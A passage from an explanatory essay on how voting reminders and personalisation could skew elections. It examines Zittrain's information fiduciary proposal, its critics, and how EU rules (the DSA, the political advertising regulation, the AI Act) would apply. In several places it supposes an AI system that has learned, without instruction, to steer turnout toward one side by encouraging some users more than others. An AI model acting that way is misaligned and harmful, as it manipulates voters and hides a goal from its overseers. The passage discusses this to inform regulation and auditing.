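Organisers could also require a proposal to win twice. This makes it harder to win by chance, but a lasting bias affects both votes. On panels of 99, A's 72% chance of winning once becomes a 52% chance of winning twice. On panels of 1,000, the chance falls only from 97% to about 93%. The delay may be more useful than the second vote, because it gives an auditor time to examine the logs and attendance records before the result takes effect. But if people lose interest and fewer take part the second time, a small organised group could have more influence.

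Designers could instead remove the AI's reason to steer the vote, for example by fixing its goal before deployment or making its learning process uninfluenceable.

### Platforms as information fiduciaries

In The New Republic, Zittrain proposed addressing digital gerrymandering by making companies that hold people's personal data "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary must put someone else's interests first, as a lawyer must with a client. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, had compared online companies to doctors and lawyers, who learn sensitive information about people and may not use it for unrelated purposes.

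Under Zittrain's proposal, the companies would promise never to personalise what people see to serve the companies' own ideological goals. They might also have to keep automatic records of every new use of personal data, and they would let users switch to an unpersonalised version of their feed or search results. The records could show that a company had used people's predicted politics to decide who saw a reminder to vote. Users could compare the two versions of their feed, but someone who never saw the reminder would have to think of switching on election day.

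Zittrain wanted companies to accept these duties voluntarily. He thought a law against digital gerrymandering would be unwise because, in the United States, the First Amendment gives companies the right to present content as they see fit, and a reminder to vote is not false. He modeled his proposal on the investment business, where advisers must put their clients' interests first but brokers need not. The government could offer tax breaks or legal immunities to companies that accepted the duties. *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy* (Balkin, 2016) describes a later version by Balkin and Zittrain, in which companies would also guarantee security and privacy and disclose breaches in return for federal incentives.

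Brookings' *Facebook, Elections, & Ethics* called the information fiduciary proposal "a big ask" for companies that owe their success to secret algorithms. The most prominent critics object that the proposal is too weak. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, fear that it would make people complacent about the power of large platforms and lead them to give up on stronger regulation. Mark Zuckerberg's apparent endorsement of the idea, reported in Open Markets Institute's *“Information Fiduciaries” Idea Won’t Fix Platform Monopolies*, may have added to their concern.

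Khan and Pozen also argue that a duty to users could conflict with the directors' duty to shareholders. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) defends the model against their criticism. The conflict seems manageable if the duty is legal, since companies already have to obey laws that reduce their profits, and investment advisers can have shareholders too. It is more serious for a voluntary promise, which directors could drop once it became expensive.

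The proposal only partly fits steering through participation. A fiduciary owes a duty to each client separately, but a selective reminder does little harm to any one user. It harms the other side as a group, including people who don't use the platform. Zittrain's ban on ideological personalisation addresses this directly, but it applies to the company's goals. An AI that had learned to favour A's supporters might be serving a goal that nobody at the company held or knew about. The record-keeping would still help in that case, if someone examined the records.

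### What European law covers

The European Union has gone further than Zittrain thought wise for the United States. Once the authorities designate a service with more than 45 million active users in the EU, the Digital Services Act requires it to reduce the risks it poses to elections, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines under the DSA*. The duty covers risks from how a service works as well as from how people use it, so it could apply to a reminder system that favoured one side by accident.

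The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) recommend ways to meet this duty. They encourage platforms to show official information about how and where to vote, partly to raise turnout. They also recommend inclusiveness and accessibility, but include no test of whether supporters of different parties see the information equally often.

An auditor could also benefit from the European Commission's advice that platforms test their election measures with randomised comparisons, give outside researchers free access to data, and publish a review after each election. A platform could follow all this advice without measuring how its reminders affect each side's turnout, but a researcher could cite the advice when asking for the data.

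The rules on political advertising are closer to Zittrain's scenario. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Its definition of political advertising includes messages "liable and designed to influence" the outcome of an election or people's voting behaviour, even if an organisation produces and sends them itself. Its definition of targeting includes using people's personal data either to select them or to exclude them.

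An organisation may use personal data to target online political advertising only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to this use. Even with consent, it may not profile people using especially sensitive data, including their political opinions. The selective reminder in Zittrain's scenario would therefore seem to break the rule if it counted as political advertising.

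It is less certain whether this would count as political advertising. *Draft guidance on political advertising*, which the Commission circulated before publishing its final version, gives the example of an organisation hiring an agency for a campaign to increase turnout, and treats this as political advertising. It also says that a slogan such as "Make your vote count", used before a referendum, is probably designed to influence the result. Even the final guidelines are not binding, as Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force* explains, so a court could take a different view.

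The draft's wording on messages that an organisation sends on its own behalf was also unclear, according to Liberties (2025), a civil liberties group. The regulation's limits on targeting apply to these messages, but its rules on labelling and publishing information about advertisements do not. Journalists, researchers and election observers can demand certain records from companies that sell political advertising services, but this right does not cover a platform's own reminder. According to the regulation's preamble, anyone who targets political advertisements online should keep records of the targeting and assess its risks every year, which gives the authorities something to inspect.

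These targeting rules have larger gaps. Official messages that only promote participation do not count as political advertising, so a government could still send reminders mainly to the districts that support it. The regulation also does not cover privately organised ballots. It would apply to a city referendum on the goal of a street-management system, but not to a chatbot developer's vote among its own users. An assembly that only gives advice is neither an election nor a referendum, so the rules probably would not cover an attempt to influence who joins it.

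An AI that steered participation without instructions would be harder to regulate, because the European Union's rule covers only messages designed to influence the vote and does not accept a message's effects alone as proof of that design. If a chatbot had learned during training to encourage some users more than others, a regulator might find a clear effect but nobody who had designed it. The Digital Services Act would be a better basis for action, but only if the chatbot belonged to a designated service.

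For generative AI on such services, the 2024 guidelines recommend basing answers on official sources, warning users about possible errors, and testing before release. These measures address wrong deadlines and polling places, but not a system that gives everyone accurate information while encouraging some people more than others to take part. The EU's AI Act classes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, but the duties for them do not apply until December 2027. A general-purpose assistant might not count as high-risk under this definition, because its developer intends it for other uses.

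The United States seems to have no comparable federal rule on selective reminders. The cases that reached American courts and regulators after 2016 and 2024 involved false instructions on how to vote and a faked caller number, and a company that sent an honest reminder to only half the electorate would have used neither.
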